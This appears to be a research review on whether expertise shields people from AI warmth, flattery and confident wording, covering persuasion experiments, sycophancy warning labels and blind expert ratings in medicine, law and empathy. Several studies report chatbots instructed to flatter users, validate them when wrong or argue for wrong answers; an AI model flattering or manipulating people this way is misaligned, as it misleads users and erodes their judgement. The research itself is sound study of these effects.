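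Changing an AI's wording may not change how confident it seems. In *But it sounded confident*, a study of AI medical advice, users generally rated the chatbot as confident whether its phrasing was confident or tentative, and the phrasing had little effect on how they saw it.

A null result in experts means little unless the same cue, in the same materials, has been shown to sway lay people. Suppose flood engineers were given the warm and neutral assistants from the flood-barrier study, and there was no difference in how much the two persuaded them. That would not show that their expertise had protected them. When the assistant gave plain explanations, the warm version persuaded lay people less, so the engineers would only have lacked the extra resistance that warmth produced in lay people. If the assistant gave personal explanations half the time, the effects of −7 and +4 would nearly cancel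 out, and a study that averaged over them would probably find no effect in anyone.

### Does knowledge weaken the effect?

Reani and colleagues based their main analysis on how human each person found the chatbot, because the same design can seem more human to one user than to another. People who found it more human trusted it more, and people with more cognitive trust saw less risk in its recommendation. Multiplying the strengths of these two links gives an indirect effect, the change in perceived risk associated with a one-point rise in perceived human-likeness through trust.

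Self-rated financial knowledge weakened the link between human-likeness and trust. The table compares people one standard deviation below average in knowledge with people one standard deviation above. The trust figures are calculated from the regression coefficients that Reani and colleagues report.

| Change for each extra point of human-likeness | Low knowledge | High knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust | 0.25 | 0.17 |
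| Affective trust | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Perceived risk, by way of cognitive trust | −0.093 | −0.060 |
| Perceived risk, directly | 0.042 | 0.161 |

The abstract incorrectly reports that knowledgeable people show "a positive direct and indirect effect" on perceived risk. The direct effect was positive, but the indirect effect was negative, with a 95% interval from −0.087 to −0.037. The mistake may come from a separate statistic that measures how the indirect effect changes as knowledge rises, which is positive because the effect becomes less negative. For knowledgeable people, as for others, a chatbot that seemed human was associated with more trust in its competence and, through that trust, with less perceived risk.

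The positive direct effect could mean that knowledgeable people are wary of a financial adviser that seems too human. However, it is uncertain whether this effect grows with knowledge. The interaction wasn't significant in the main regression, and its p-value ranged from 0.049 to 0.20 in other versions of the analysis.

This is weak evidence of protection, because participants were not randomly assigned to see the chatbot as human. The eight versions of the chatbot accounted for less than 2% of the variation in how human people rated it. Most of the rest came from differences between participants, and someone who likes chatbots may both see them as human and trust them. The researchers did assign the friendly style at random, but the paper does not report the direct test, which is whether that style raised trust less in people who knew more about finance. Even with 1,256 people, that test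 would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the effect of style differed between the more and less knowledgeable halves of the sample by at least about 0.32 standard deviations. The style changed ratings of human-likeness by only 0.18 standard deviations.

People who rated their knowledge higher also had more affective trust in the chatbot (a correlation of 0.33) and found it more human (0.26). Their affective trust depended less on how human the chatbot seemed, but the coefficients imply that it was higher than less knowledgeable people's at every point on the human-likeness scale. An expert could therefore be less sensitive to a persona than a novice and still trust it more.

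Rahman and colleagues also compared 88 investors who called themselves advanced or expert with 152 who called themselves beginners or intermediate. They describe this analysis as exploratory.

| | Advanced or expert | Beginner or intermediate | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement towards the AI's ranking | 0.96 | 1.40 | No |
| Changed their ranking | 38.6% | 52.0% | No |
| Gain in confidence, in points out of 100 | 4.0 | 8.8 | Yes |
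| Felt influenced by the AI, from 1 to 7 | 4.29 | 5.14 | Yes |
| Moral trust in the AI, from 0 to 7 | 5.46 | 4.75 | Yes |

The more experienced investors seem to have moved less overall, although the difference could be due to chance given the number of comparisons. This doesn't show whether the AI's manner affected them less. Rahman and colleagues tested for this and found no reliable interaction between expertise and either style or personal references. One test, on whether personal references made people change their ranking, gave p = 0.042 before correction and 0.50 after.

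This doesn't show that expertise makes no difference to the effect. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.37 standard deviations when it compared one half of the sample with the other. A test of protection against style has to split the sample into four unequal cells, the smallest with 36 people. In units of one standard deviation, its standard error is about

√(1/36 + 1/52 + 1/84 + 1/68) ≈ 0.27

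The effect of style would have to differ between the two groups by about 0.76 standard deviations, or 2.8 times the standard error of that difference, to have an 80% chance of being detected.

Such a test can rule out little. The personal references increased movement towards the AI by about 0.32 standard deviations on average. If experienced investors had been completely protected, the whole effect would have come from the other 152 people, and the gap between the groups would have been about 0.5 standard deviations. The experiment would have had slightly less than an even chance of detecting that gap. If expertise only halved an effect of 0.32 standard deviations, a study would need about 4,900 people, half of them experts, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

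Style had hardly any average effect for expertise to protect against. Since no ranking was correct, moving less towards the AI didn't indicate better judgement.

### Arguing with an AI that may be wrong

Questions with right answers allow a better test of whether knowledge helps. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments with such questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic. In one question, people had to decide which is smoother, a billiard ball or a model of the Earth shrunk to the same size. Participants answered 30 questions and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong. Afterwards they could change their minds.

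People who rated themselves more expert in a field started out more confident and more accurate. But self-rated expertise didn't predict resistance to the adviser's arguments in physics (p = 0.65), in logic (p = 0.92) or across all fields (p = 0.40). In probability, people who claimed more expertise were slightly easier to persuade (p = 0.036), but this may be a chance result among several tests.

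Need for cognition, the enjoyment of effortful thinking, did predict resistance. In the three experiments that measured it, the adviser's success rate fell by 3.9 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in the trait. After correcting for the number of traits tested, this result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054), but a similar result for changes in confidence remained significant (p = 0.009). This fits the persuasion models, in which ability helps only if people are motivated to use it. Jones and colleagues suggest that expertise might be less useful than a willingness to think carefully about the arguments.

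That conclusion may underestimate expertise, because the experiments had little chance of detecting its effect. Only 3% of the self-ratings were "Advanced", and in three of the four experiments the participants were undergraduates. The ratings were also a weak measure of who could answer the questions, since each extra unit of self-rated expertise raised the odds of a right answer by only about 7%. If a person's self-rating in physics barely predicts whether they can answer a physics question, it is unlikely to predict much about how they do in an argument about the answer.

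The choice of questions may also have hidden a benefit of knowledge. In the first two experiments, the last and most important conversation was about the questions each participant felt least sure of. A student who knew a lot of physics would probably have discussed another subject with the adviser, or one of the few physics questions she found hard. This usefully tests what happens at the edge of a person's knowledge, but it leaves out the questions on which knowledge should help most.

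Knowledge seemed to help people who were both right and sure of it. When people started with the right answer and 50% confidence, a model that argued for the wrong one persuaded an estimated 82% of them. At 90% confidence, it persuaded 60%. Among people who started with the wrong answer, the model corrected 83% at 50% confidence and 77% at 90%. More confident people were therefore harder to mislead but not much harder to correct. Still, 60% is a high rate, and confidence was a poor guide to who was right, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

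Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. When a model flattered a participant at some point in the conversation, its odds of winning them over were about 1.8 times as high, after adjusting for its other tactics. The odds were 2.5 times as high when it flattered them in its first message.

Jones and colleagues did not assign flattery at random, however, and a model may flatter people who already seem to be changing their minds. They tried to rule this out by controlling for whether the participant's first message expressed disagreement or asked probing questions, but a person can signal openness in other ways. Flattery also isn't necessary for persuasion. On matched questions, GPT-4.5 used it in 40% of conversations and GPT-5 in 8%, yet GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it in their first conversation. To learn whether experts discount flattery, researchers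 would have to add it to some arguments at random and compare its effect on people who do and don't know the subject.

### Noticing influence and resisting it

Knowing how chatbots behave is different from knowing physics or finance. Subject knowledge couldn't help in the flood-barrier experiment, because the city and its barrier were fictional. But Yazan and colleagues also asked people how familiar they were with seven AI-related terms. Those who said they were more familiar trusted the assistant's competence less but were more likely to follow its advice (p = 0.008). Yazan and colleagues suggest that these people may have overestimated their ability to judge the assistant, or used its arguments while thinking little of it, but they tested neither explanation. They also didn't test whether warmth had a different effect on people with more AI literacy, so the result is only about reliance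 in general.

Objective tests of AI literacy may give different results from self-ratings. Yazan and colleagues cite research by Tully, Longoni and Appel in which people who scored lower on such tests were more receptive to AI. Being receptive to AI isn't the same as following its advice, but the contrast suggests that people's ratings of their own AI literacy may partly measure their confidence.

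Another approach is to tell people about a model's faults and test whether that protects them. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat whatever they had done as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label above the chat, and a second saw only a notice that the chatbot was an AI. A third saw a warning that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and a fourth saw the same warning with a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

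The notice that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect. Both warnings made people trust the chatbot less, see it as less objective and feel less inclined to use it again, but these effects were small (0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations). Neither warning significantly changed people's belief that they were in the right or their intention to apologise or make amends. People who saw the warnings also felt just as understood and cared for as those who saw no label, which may explain why the flattery still influenced them.

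The title is a little stronger than the evidence. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided in advance that a benefit of 0.15 standard deviations would be worthwhile. They measured how each of the two warnings affected participants' feeling of being in the right and their intention to make amends, and only one of these four results rules out a benefit of that size. The warnings may therefore have helped slightly. The experiment also had no group that talked to a more balanced chatbot, so it can't show what share of the sycophancy's influence remained despite the warnings.

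Other experiments have also found that people can notice influence without resisting it. The investors in the study by Rahman and colleagues could tell when the AI was using facts about their lives. They rated its advice as much more personal and felt more influenced by it, but still moved towards it. Those who started furthest from the AI's ranking thought it less correct than others did, yet moved further towards it, partly because they had more room to move. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, people whose adviser had argued for four wrong answers in a row still accepted its advice on 61% of the final questions, which they felt unsure about. In a survey afterwards, they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7.

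Professional staff show this gap too. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones on average but still accepted half of the wrong ones. They may have doubted a recommendation but had no better answer or no way to check it.

Ratings of sincerity are a particularly poor guide to influence. The investors' moral trust, in the table above, combined ratings of how ethical and how sincere the AI seemed. The more experienced investors rated the AI higher on this measure than the others did but, if anything, were influenced less by it. Warning labels lowered moral trust on a version of the same scale without clearly changing the AI's influence. An expert may therefore have followed an AI they rated as insincere or ignored one they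 rated as sincere.

Feedback on specific answers worked better than general warnings. Jones and colleagues told some participants the right answer after each conversation. By the final question, these participants followed the adviser 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that wasn't significant. People without feedback had often rejected the always-wrong adviser's claims in earlier conversations, but this didn't make them more sceptical of its later ones.

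Domain experts can often check an AI's answers and so give themselves feedback, an advantage that self-rated expertise may not capture. A pharmacist who looks up three doses that a chatbot gave her and finds two of them wrong is in much the same position as the participants who saw the right answers. This helps only if she checks the answers, and only on questions where she can tell what the right answer is.

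### Self-rated and verified expertise

None of these experiments can show whether expertise protects professionals, because people's ratings of their own knowledge reflect their confidence as well as what they know. The research on overclaiming found that people who feel knowledgeable also claim to recognise things that don't exist. Talking to the chatbot may also change the rating. Reani and colleagues list self-assessed knowledge among the questions people answered after the chat, and a friendly explanation of investing could have made them feel better informed.

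These faults can bias the results in either direction. If self-ratings are only loosely related to knowledge, each group will contain many people who belong in the other, and any real protection will look smaller than it is. But self-ratings can also make confidence look like protection from expertise, because someone who ignores an AI out of confidence will resist its wrong advice whether or not she knows the subject. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of research on clinical AI, cites studies in which experts were less likely to follow wrong advice, and another in which people with more self-confidence were less likely to follow it. An experiment that relies on self-ratings can't separate the effect of knowledge from that of confidence.

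Studies of credentialed professionals avoid this problem, but they have mostly varied something other than the AI's manner. *Do as AI say* varied whether diagnostic advice supposedly came from an AI or a person. Physicians with less task expertise agreed with the advice more, although physicians at every level often failed to reject it when it was wrong. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists who began with the right answer kept it in 85.6% of cases where the AI gave wrong advice. But those who began with the wrong answer adopted right advice only 10% of the time, so the dermatologists may have distrusted the AI in general.

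A brief search found no experiment that tested credentialed professionals with AIs that differed in warmth, and none that compared how a confident tone affects professionals and lay people. In related work, Adam and colleagues (2022) gave clinicians and non-experts AI advice that either told them what to do or only described the situation, and Prinster and colleagues (2024) studied how physicians respond to an AI's stated confidence.

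Two studies of physicians varied or recorded other features of how an AI presents its advice. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, some of the advice came with marks on the image. Physicians who weren't specialists in reading X-rays benefited considerably from the marked advice. But all the advice was correct, so a stronger response to it was an advantage. It is unclear whether marks would also have made these physicians easier to mislead when the advice was wrong.

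Citations come closer to a confidence cue. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with help from a language model. When their own answer was right and the model's was wrong, they kept theirs 92% of the time if the model gave no supporting citation and 35% if it gave one. Citations also made them more willing to accept good advice, raising the rate at which they switched from a wrong answer to the model's right one from 34% to 77%.

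Without citations, the physicians accepted 34% of right advice and 8% of wrong advice. With citations, they accepted 77% and 65%. In signal detection terms, their criterion fell from about 0.9 to −0.6, from strong reluctance to accept advice to readiness to accept it. Their sensitivity also fell, from about 1.0 to 0.35, so they were worse at telling good advice from bad when it came with a citation. These estimates are approximate because the rate for right advice comes from questions the physicians had got wrong, and the rate for wrong advice from questions they had got right.

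The citations may not explain all of the difference. The physicians' results were sorted by whether the model's advice happened to have a supporting citation, and apparently nobody added or removed citations at random. The model may have cited sources more often on questions where its mistakes were plausible, or where physicians knew less. Physicians also have good reason to give weight to a source that supports a claim, so some of the change may reflect evidence rather than just apparent authority. The study included no lay people, so it can't show whether medical training made the physicians less susceptible to citations than anyone else. But if citations caused even half of the difference, a confidence cue can still substantially mislead people with verified expertise.

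## Blind ratings of AI answers by professionals and lay people

In a blind rating study, evaluators read answers without knowing who or what wrote them, and score each answer or choose the better of two. This stops them from marking an answer down because it came from a machine. Physicians, law professors and people who give advice for a living have taken part in such studies, but seldom alongside lay raters who judged the same answers on the same scale.

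Raters who don't know which answers came from a chatbot still see its persona, because its sympathy, praise and assured wording are part of the text. If clinicians prefer the chatbot's answers, researchers can measure the style of the winning answers, but a correlation between style and winning can't show that the style caused the preference. For example, if longer answers about back pain win, the raters may like long answers, or the longer answers may be the only ones that mention which symptoms call for a trip to hospital. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to change the style and keep the content, or plant errors in the answers and see who notices them.

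### Answers with planted errors

For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress. Some versions were correct, and others contained deliberate factual errors. Some imitated the spelling or grammar of a person learning English. Each kind came in two lengths, about 100 words and about 50. Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk made 5,280 comparisons between versions, and 20 people whom Wu and Aji call experts made 200 of the same comparisons.

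The table gives the results as Elo ratings, which come from chess and rise with each win. A version rated 100 points above another should beat it about 64% of the time.

| Version of the answer | Crowd workers | "Experts" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct but short | 970 | 1029 |
| Correct, with spelling mistakes | 1041 | 1138 |
| Correct, with grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 1108 |
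| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 |

The crowd workers rated answers with several major errors above short correct answers. Their ratings imply they would choose the wrong answer over the short one 58% of the time, compared with 31% for the experts. They also rated the answers with major errors about as highly as correct answers in bad grammar, while the experts rated the ungrammatical answers more than 200 points higher.

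The experts in Wu and Aji's study were trained and probably more careful lay raters rather than domain experts. They held master's degrees from English-speaking countries and had attended two tutorials on how to judge the answers. Wu and Aji had removed the questions that called for expertise, and raters needed no special knowledge to catch the major errors, such as an answer that recommended ten cups of coffee a day for dealing with stress.

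These ratings also allow a rough test of whether expertise protects evaluators, because length varied while correctness stayed the same. Shortening a correct answer lowered its rating by 121 points with the crowd and 133 with the experts. Adding major errors to a full-length answer lowered its rating by 66 points with the crowd and 270 with the experts. The experts therefore penalized errors far more than the crowd did, but penalized shortness about as much. Part of the penalty for shortness is deserved, since a short answer usually tells the reader less. The test is also imprecise, because each of the experts' ratings rests on only about 33 comparisons.

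Wu and Aji describe the experts as the judges least biased towards length, since they chose the longer answer in 52% of comparisons and the crowd did so in 57%. These percentages don't separate the effect of length from that of other differences between the answers. The experts based more of their choices on errors than the crowd did, so length decided fewer of them. They could therefore have chosen the longer answer less often even if they penalised short answers as heavily as the crowd did when nothing else was wrong with them.

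In a second round, Wu and Aji asked for separate ratings of accuracy, helpfulness and language. The experts gave full-length correct answers 1180 points for accuracy and short correct answers 1040, although neither contained factual errors. The crowd gave them 1056 and 963. This looks like a halo effect, in which an impression of one quality, such as thoroughness, affects the rating of another, such as accuracy. The experts showed it at least as much as the crowd.

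The crowd workers probably missed most of the major errors, rather than noticing them and forgiving them because the answers were otherwise helpful. They rated accuracy separately, so any errors they noticed should have lowered that rating. But full-length answers with major errors scored 1030 for accuracy, only 26 points below the correct ones.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo tested assertive wording itself rather than length, which is at best an indirect sign of authority. They instructed language models to answer in a more or less assertive style, and crowd workers rated the answers and marked any errors they found. The researchers then checked a sample more carefully themselves. The crowd workers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and they missed more when the wording was assertive.

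Because the researchers varied the wording, this is better evidence of cause than a correlation would be. But it provides little evidence about experts. The researchers counted their own annotations as correct, so the comparison can't show whether assertive wording also hid errors from them. They specialized in language models, not in the subjects of the answers, and they knew what the experiment was about.

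Both experiments used models from 2023 and focused more on lay raters than on experts. The more recent studies use professional raters, but they mostly compare plausible answers from stronger models, without planting errors or varying the tone.

### Medical answers

The best-known blind comparison in medicine had only professional raters. *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers et al., 2023) compared physicians' answers to 195 questions on Reddit with ChatGPT's answers to the same questions. Licensed health professionals preferred the chatbot's answer in 78.6% of evaluations. They rated 78.5% of the chatbot's answers good or very good in quality, compared with 22.1% of the physicians', and rated 45.1% of the chatbot's answers empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'.

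Ayers and colleagues had no lay raters. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) used 300 lay raters as well as physicians. The researchers collected 150 questions and physicians' replies from the telemedicine site HealthTap, and had GPT-3, a model from 2020, answer the same questions. Four physicians judged the accuracy of the AI answers and found 56% sound and 44% doubtful. An answer counted as doubtful if most of the physicians' verdicts on it were "maybe" or worse.

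In one of three experiments, about 100 lay participants each read ten answers without knowing the source. The first row of the table gives the share of answers they judged valid, and the other rows give average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Sound AI answers | Doubtful AI answers | Physicians' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthy | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
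| Complete and satisfactory | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Understood the answer | 4.58 | 4.48 | 3.97 |
| Would follow the advice | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

Participants rated the sound AI answers significantly higher than the physicians' on validity, trust and completeness. They rated the doubtful AI answers about the same as the physicians', and were about equally willing to follow all three. They accepted 95% of the sound answers and 87% of the doubtful ones, which gives a signal detection sensitivity of about 0.5 and a criterion of about −1.4. They could barely tell the two kinds apart and accepted nearly everything, but doubtful answers aren't always wrong, so accepting some of them may have been reasonable.

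Six physicians' blind ratings showed no significant difference between the AI's and the physicians' answers in accuracy, strength or completeness. The abstract reports that both experts and lay people found the AI's answers "more thorough and accurate", but these results don't support that claim for the physicians. The physicians seem to have been less impressed by the AI than the lay readers were. They weren't shown the same content in a plainer style, so it is unclear whether they discounted the AI's polish or recognised its doubtful answers.

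Three physicians who knew which answers came from the AI rated those answers significantly lower on all three measures than a different group of physicians who rated them blind. This may reflect a bias against AI, as Shekar and colleagues conclude, but the three who knew the source had also already judged the same AI answers once for accuracy. With so few people in each group, one or two harsh raters could account for much of the difference.

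In another experiment, Shekar and colleagues told each lay participant at random that all the answers came from a doctor, an AI or a doctor with AI help. Participants trusted sound AI answers more if they thought a doctor had written them. The doctor label did not significantly change their trust in the doubtful AI answers, and labels had little effect on the other ratings.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) asked three newer models, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to reply to 30 medical questions from Reddit. Five physicians and ten lay people rated every reply without knowing which model wrote it. The physicians saw clear differences between the models, rating ChatGPT highest for accuracy and completeness and lowest for potential harm. The lay people rated all three about equally well.

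The physicians rated consistency, accuracy, completeness, urgency and harm, while the lay people rated how easy each reply was to understand and act on, and how trustworthy it was. Because the two groups rated different qualities, their ratings don't show that physicians can see past fluent writing while lay people can't. All three models may really have been equally easy to understand, although the lay raters found ChatGPT's replies, which the physicians judged more accurate and complete, harder to follow.

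The sample was also small, and most of the physicians were still in training. They flagged invented facts in less than 1% of each model's replies, so the study provides little evidence about who would catch a false answer written in a pleasant tone.

### A halo or better content?

The clinicians' preference in the study by Ayers and colleagues has two main explanations. One is a halo effect. The chatbot sounded kind and thorough, which may have raised the clinicians' opinion of its medical advice. The other is that its advice was better. ChatGPT's answers averaged 211 words and the physicians' 52, so ChatGPT's had more room to cover what else the problem might be and when to see a doctor. The physicians were also volunteers on a public forum, and they may have given much worse answers there than they would give their own patients.

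The results fit either explanation. Longer physician answers scored higher than short ones but still lower than the chatbot's, so length alone probably doesn't account for the preference. But the clinicians, who were also co-authors of the paper, gave each answer a general mark for quality and didn't check it separately for false statements, so a kind tone could easily have raised that mark through a halo effect. The higher marks for empathy don't require a halo effect, because a kind tone is part of what empathy means.

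Shekar and colleagues come closer to ruling out length as an explanation, since their AI and physician answers had about the same number of words. They also found no significant differences in sentiment or in a standard readability score. Their conclusion that the language of the answers can't have confounded the ratings goes too far, because participants found the AI's answers significantly easier to understand. The readability score depends on word and sentence length and ignores typing errors. One physician's answer about taping injured fingers has several typing errors, as well as run-on sentences, while the AI's answer to the same question is tidy. Tidy prose is a confidence cue, but it also helps patients follow the advice.

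Professional advisers outside medicine show a similar preference. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), Kumar, Zhang and colleagues recruited 161 people whose jobs involve giving advice, including teachers, therapists, personal trainers and human resources staff. They call these raters experts but concede that they may not technically be. The raters judged replies to 50 Reddit posts about self-discipline, with two well-liked Reddit comments and two chatbot replies for each post. They rated the chatbot replies higher for effectiveness, clarity, fit to the person, and support and respect.

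The raters often recognised the chatbots' replies as AI-written, so the ratings weren't blind in practice, but the raters still preferred those replies. They also rated GPT-4o as slightly more focused on pleasing the person than GPT-5, yet gave it slightly higher marks for nearly everything else. They may have noticed the flattery and failed to discount it, or GPT-4o's advice may have been good enough to outweigh it.

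One result is weak evidence against a halo effect. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues asked the raters to rank the four replies overall, then again by how much each would help someone who followed the advice for several months. The chatbots' lead grew in the second ranking, whereas it might have shrunk if the preference had come from a pleasant first impression. However, the raters had just scored and ranked the same replies, so their first impression could have carried over.

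A follow-up study with 49 raters tested whether the chatbots' advantage came from style or content. A language model edited the top Reddit comments, with instructions to keep the writer's voice and message and make only small changes. The edited comments scored much higher than the originals had in the first study, and raters ranked them best among four kinds of edited advice. However, the edits also nearly tripled the average length, from 113 words to 317. A second set of edits, which followed suggestions from the first study's raters and stayed close to the original length at 120 words, ranked last. The longer edits may have won because they sounded more thorough or because they contained more advice, and the experiment can't separate the two.

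Researchers could settle much of this by having a clinician specify the facts each answer must contain, then writing a flat and a warm version of each answer at equal length. If clinicians rated the warm versions as more accurate, that would be a halo effect. Comparing their ratings with lay people's ratings of the same answers would test whether expertise protects against it.

### Legal answers

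*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) asked British lay people how confident they would feel about acting on legal advice. Lawyers and ChatGPT had each answered the same 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law. Fifty participants who didn't know the source gave ChatGPT's advice an average of 7.23 out of 9 and the lawyers' advice 6.74. Another 50, who did know the source, rated the two about equally. In a second experiment with 78 new participants, people who didn't know the source again rated ChatGPT's advice higher, but by a smaller margin (7.08 to 6.82).

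The chatbot did better than the lawyers even though its answers were shorter, averaging 124 words to their 170. Its language was more complex, and Schneiders and colleagues suggest that readers may have mistaken complexity for quality. They also note that lawyers tend to hedge, while chatbots often sound too sure.

One example from the study shows why a lay reader would struggle to choose between ChatGPT's answer and a lawyer's. A user asks about a ticket that his father received under section 5(1)(a) of "the Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT repeats this name and explains what the section supposedly forbids. The lawyer says he presumes the user means section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984. The lawyer's answer is more careful, but it may sound less certain to someone who doesn't know the statute. Legal training doesn't always prevent such mistakes, as some lawyers have filed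 chatbots' invented citations in court. Nobody checked the accuracy of the 18 pairs of answers, so it is unclear how often the participants preferred worse advice.

*Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) found that experts judging work in their own field strongly preferred AI answers. Sixteen American professors of contract law wrote short answers to questions students might ask in office hours, such as whether an offer expires when the other side makes a counteroffer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a related tool that could consult the course textbook, answered the same questions. The professors made 2,918 blind comparisons, choosing the answer they would rather give a student. If legal expertise made people discount a chatbot's manner, one might expect lawyers to like its answers less than lay people do.

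Sixteen professors compared AI answers with their colleagues' and preferred the AI's about 75% of the time. Each of them preferred the AI's answers in at least 56% of comparisons. They flagged 12.1% of their colleagues' answers as harmful to learning, compared with 3.5% of the AI's. The professors whose own answers were preferred most often chose the AI's answers about as often as the others did, but a sample of 16 is large enough to reveal only a strong pattern.

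To see whether style could explain this, Salinas and colleagues measured seven features of each answer's wording and sentence structure and estimated how each was related to winning, with the others held constant. The table converts their coefficients into odds ratios. A ratio of 1.5 would mean that an answer one standard deviation higher than its rival on that feature had 50% higher odds of winning.

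| Feature | Odds of winning | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.89 | 1.61 to 2.21 |
| Confident tone | 1.06 | 0.97 to 1.16 |
| Nuanced reasoning | 1.02 | 0.94 to 1.10 |
| Organisation | 0.99 | 0.89 to 1.11 |
| Legal reference points | 0.94 | 0.87 to 1.03 |
| Ease of reading | 0.77 | 0.68 to 0.88 |
| Teaching support, such as questions to the student | 0.69 | 0.60 to 0.79 |

Length was the only feature with a significant positive link to winning. Confident tone had no significant link, and the interval makes a strong one unlikely, so the professors were probably not just choosing whichever answer sounded surer. The AI's answers also won more often than these seven features together predicted, which suggests that the professors were responding to something else, plausibly the quality of the legal analysis.

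This is evidence against a simple effect of tone, but it doesn't prove that the professors were immune to tone. Nobody varied the tone while keeping the legal content the same, so an opposite effect could hide a real one. One question was about when a promise based on moral obligation is enforceable, and the professor who wrote it noted that the legal standard is vague. An answer that stated a flat rule would sound confident but be misleading. If professors were drawn to the confidence but marked the answer down for its false certainty, the two effects could cancel out and leave no visible link between tone and winning. The measure of tone was also crude. A computer can count assertive words but may miss the confidence conveyed by a fluent, well-ordered explanation, and errors in measuring a feature usually make its link to the outcome look weaker.

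The seven features did not include warmth. Salinas and colleagues left praise and encouragement in the answers, and told the professors not to treat an opening such as "This is a great question!" as a sign of AI, because many of their colleagues had written similar ones. The professors may have liked the praise and encouragement, ignored it or found it irritating.

Better content could explain the preference for the AI's answers without a halo effect. The professors had about three minutes for each answer and were asked not to look anything up. One professor won about half of the comparisons with the AI, and another won only 3%. The share of a professor's answers that colleagues flagged as harmful ranged from 1% to almost 40%.

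The links with length and ease of reading can have different explanations depending on who the raters are. Both the British lay readers and the American professors preferred the more difficult prose. A professor may choose a harder answer because it states a doctrine precisely, while a lay reader who can't check the doctrine may take difficulty as a sign of expertise. But dense prose could also impress professors, and the correlation would be the same either way.

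The size of the preference also cannot be compared across the two studies. The professors chose between pairs of answers about American contract law, and the lay readers scored single answers about British traffic, planning and property law. The human answers used for comparison also differed, since the British lawyers sometimes took days or weeks to reply.

### Judging empathy

Warmth can distract from the content of medical or legal answers, but in emotional support it is part of the content, and some people are experts in judging it. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared three such experts with crowd workers and language models. All of them rated 200 text conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another offered support. They answered 21 questions in total, drawn from four schemes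 for measuring empathy. The study shows what experts look for in sympathetic language, but it can't show how they react to an AI's sympathy because the supporters were all human.

The measure of agreement is weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement. It is 0 when two raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly.

| Raters compared | Median agreement over 21 questions |
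|---|---|
| One expert with another | 0.58 |
| Experts with the language model | 0.60 |
| Experts with crowd workers | 0.33 |

The paper's discussion gives the last figure as 0.20, but the median of the values in its table is 0.33. Agreement among the experts was far from complete and varied by question. They agreed well on whether the supporter gave practical advice (0.69 to 0.81) and less well on whether the reply conveyed an understanding of the person's feelings (0.26 to 0.62). Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues found that experts agree most about things visible in the text, such as advice or a follow-up question, and least when they have to guess at intentions or feelings. This fits the research on lie detection, in which professional training did little to help people judge what a speaker really felt.

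Crowd workers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues call this empathy inflation, and suggest that lay people give supporters credit for good intentions. The label may not fit every case, because three of the questions are about faults, such as dismissing the person's feelings, where a higher rating is less favourable.

The two groups agreed most about warmth itself. On whether the reply expresses warmth, compassion or concern, the crowd's agreement with the experts was 0.70, higher than the experts' agreement with one another (0.35 to 0.56). The crowd's figure is somewhat inflated because it uses the middle of three expert ratings, which smooths out individual quirks, but lay people could clearly recognise a warm reply. They agreed with the experts much less on whether the reply would make the person feel understood, validated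 or cared for (0.14 to 0.20).

In one conversation, the supporter replied, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts marked this as dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everyone goes through. Only one of four crowd workers agreed. Another thought it validated the person's emotions, a third thought it encouraged them to say more, and the fourth thought it showed understanding. At least one crowd worker saw validation or understanding in 48% of the conversations in that set that the experts found dismissive. The experts never contradicted one another in this way.

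These experts have task expertise in the language that makes up warmth cues, which seems to help them distinguish friendly words from words that respond to what a person said. A chatbot that opens every reply with "I'm so sorry to hear that" should therefore impress them less than it impresses other people. This is a guess that could be tested by adding such phrases to some replies and not others. Lower ratings may only mean that the experts are stricter with everyone. Their skill also differs from a cardiologist's or a lawyer's, and the study provides no evidence that training in another profession would help people recognize hollow sympathy.

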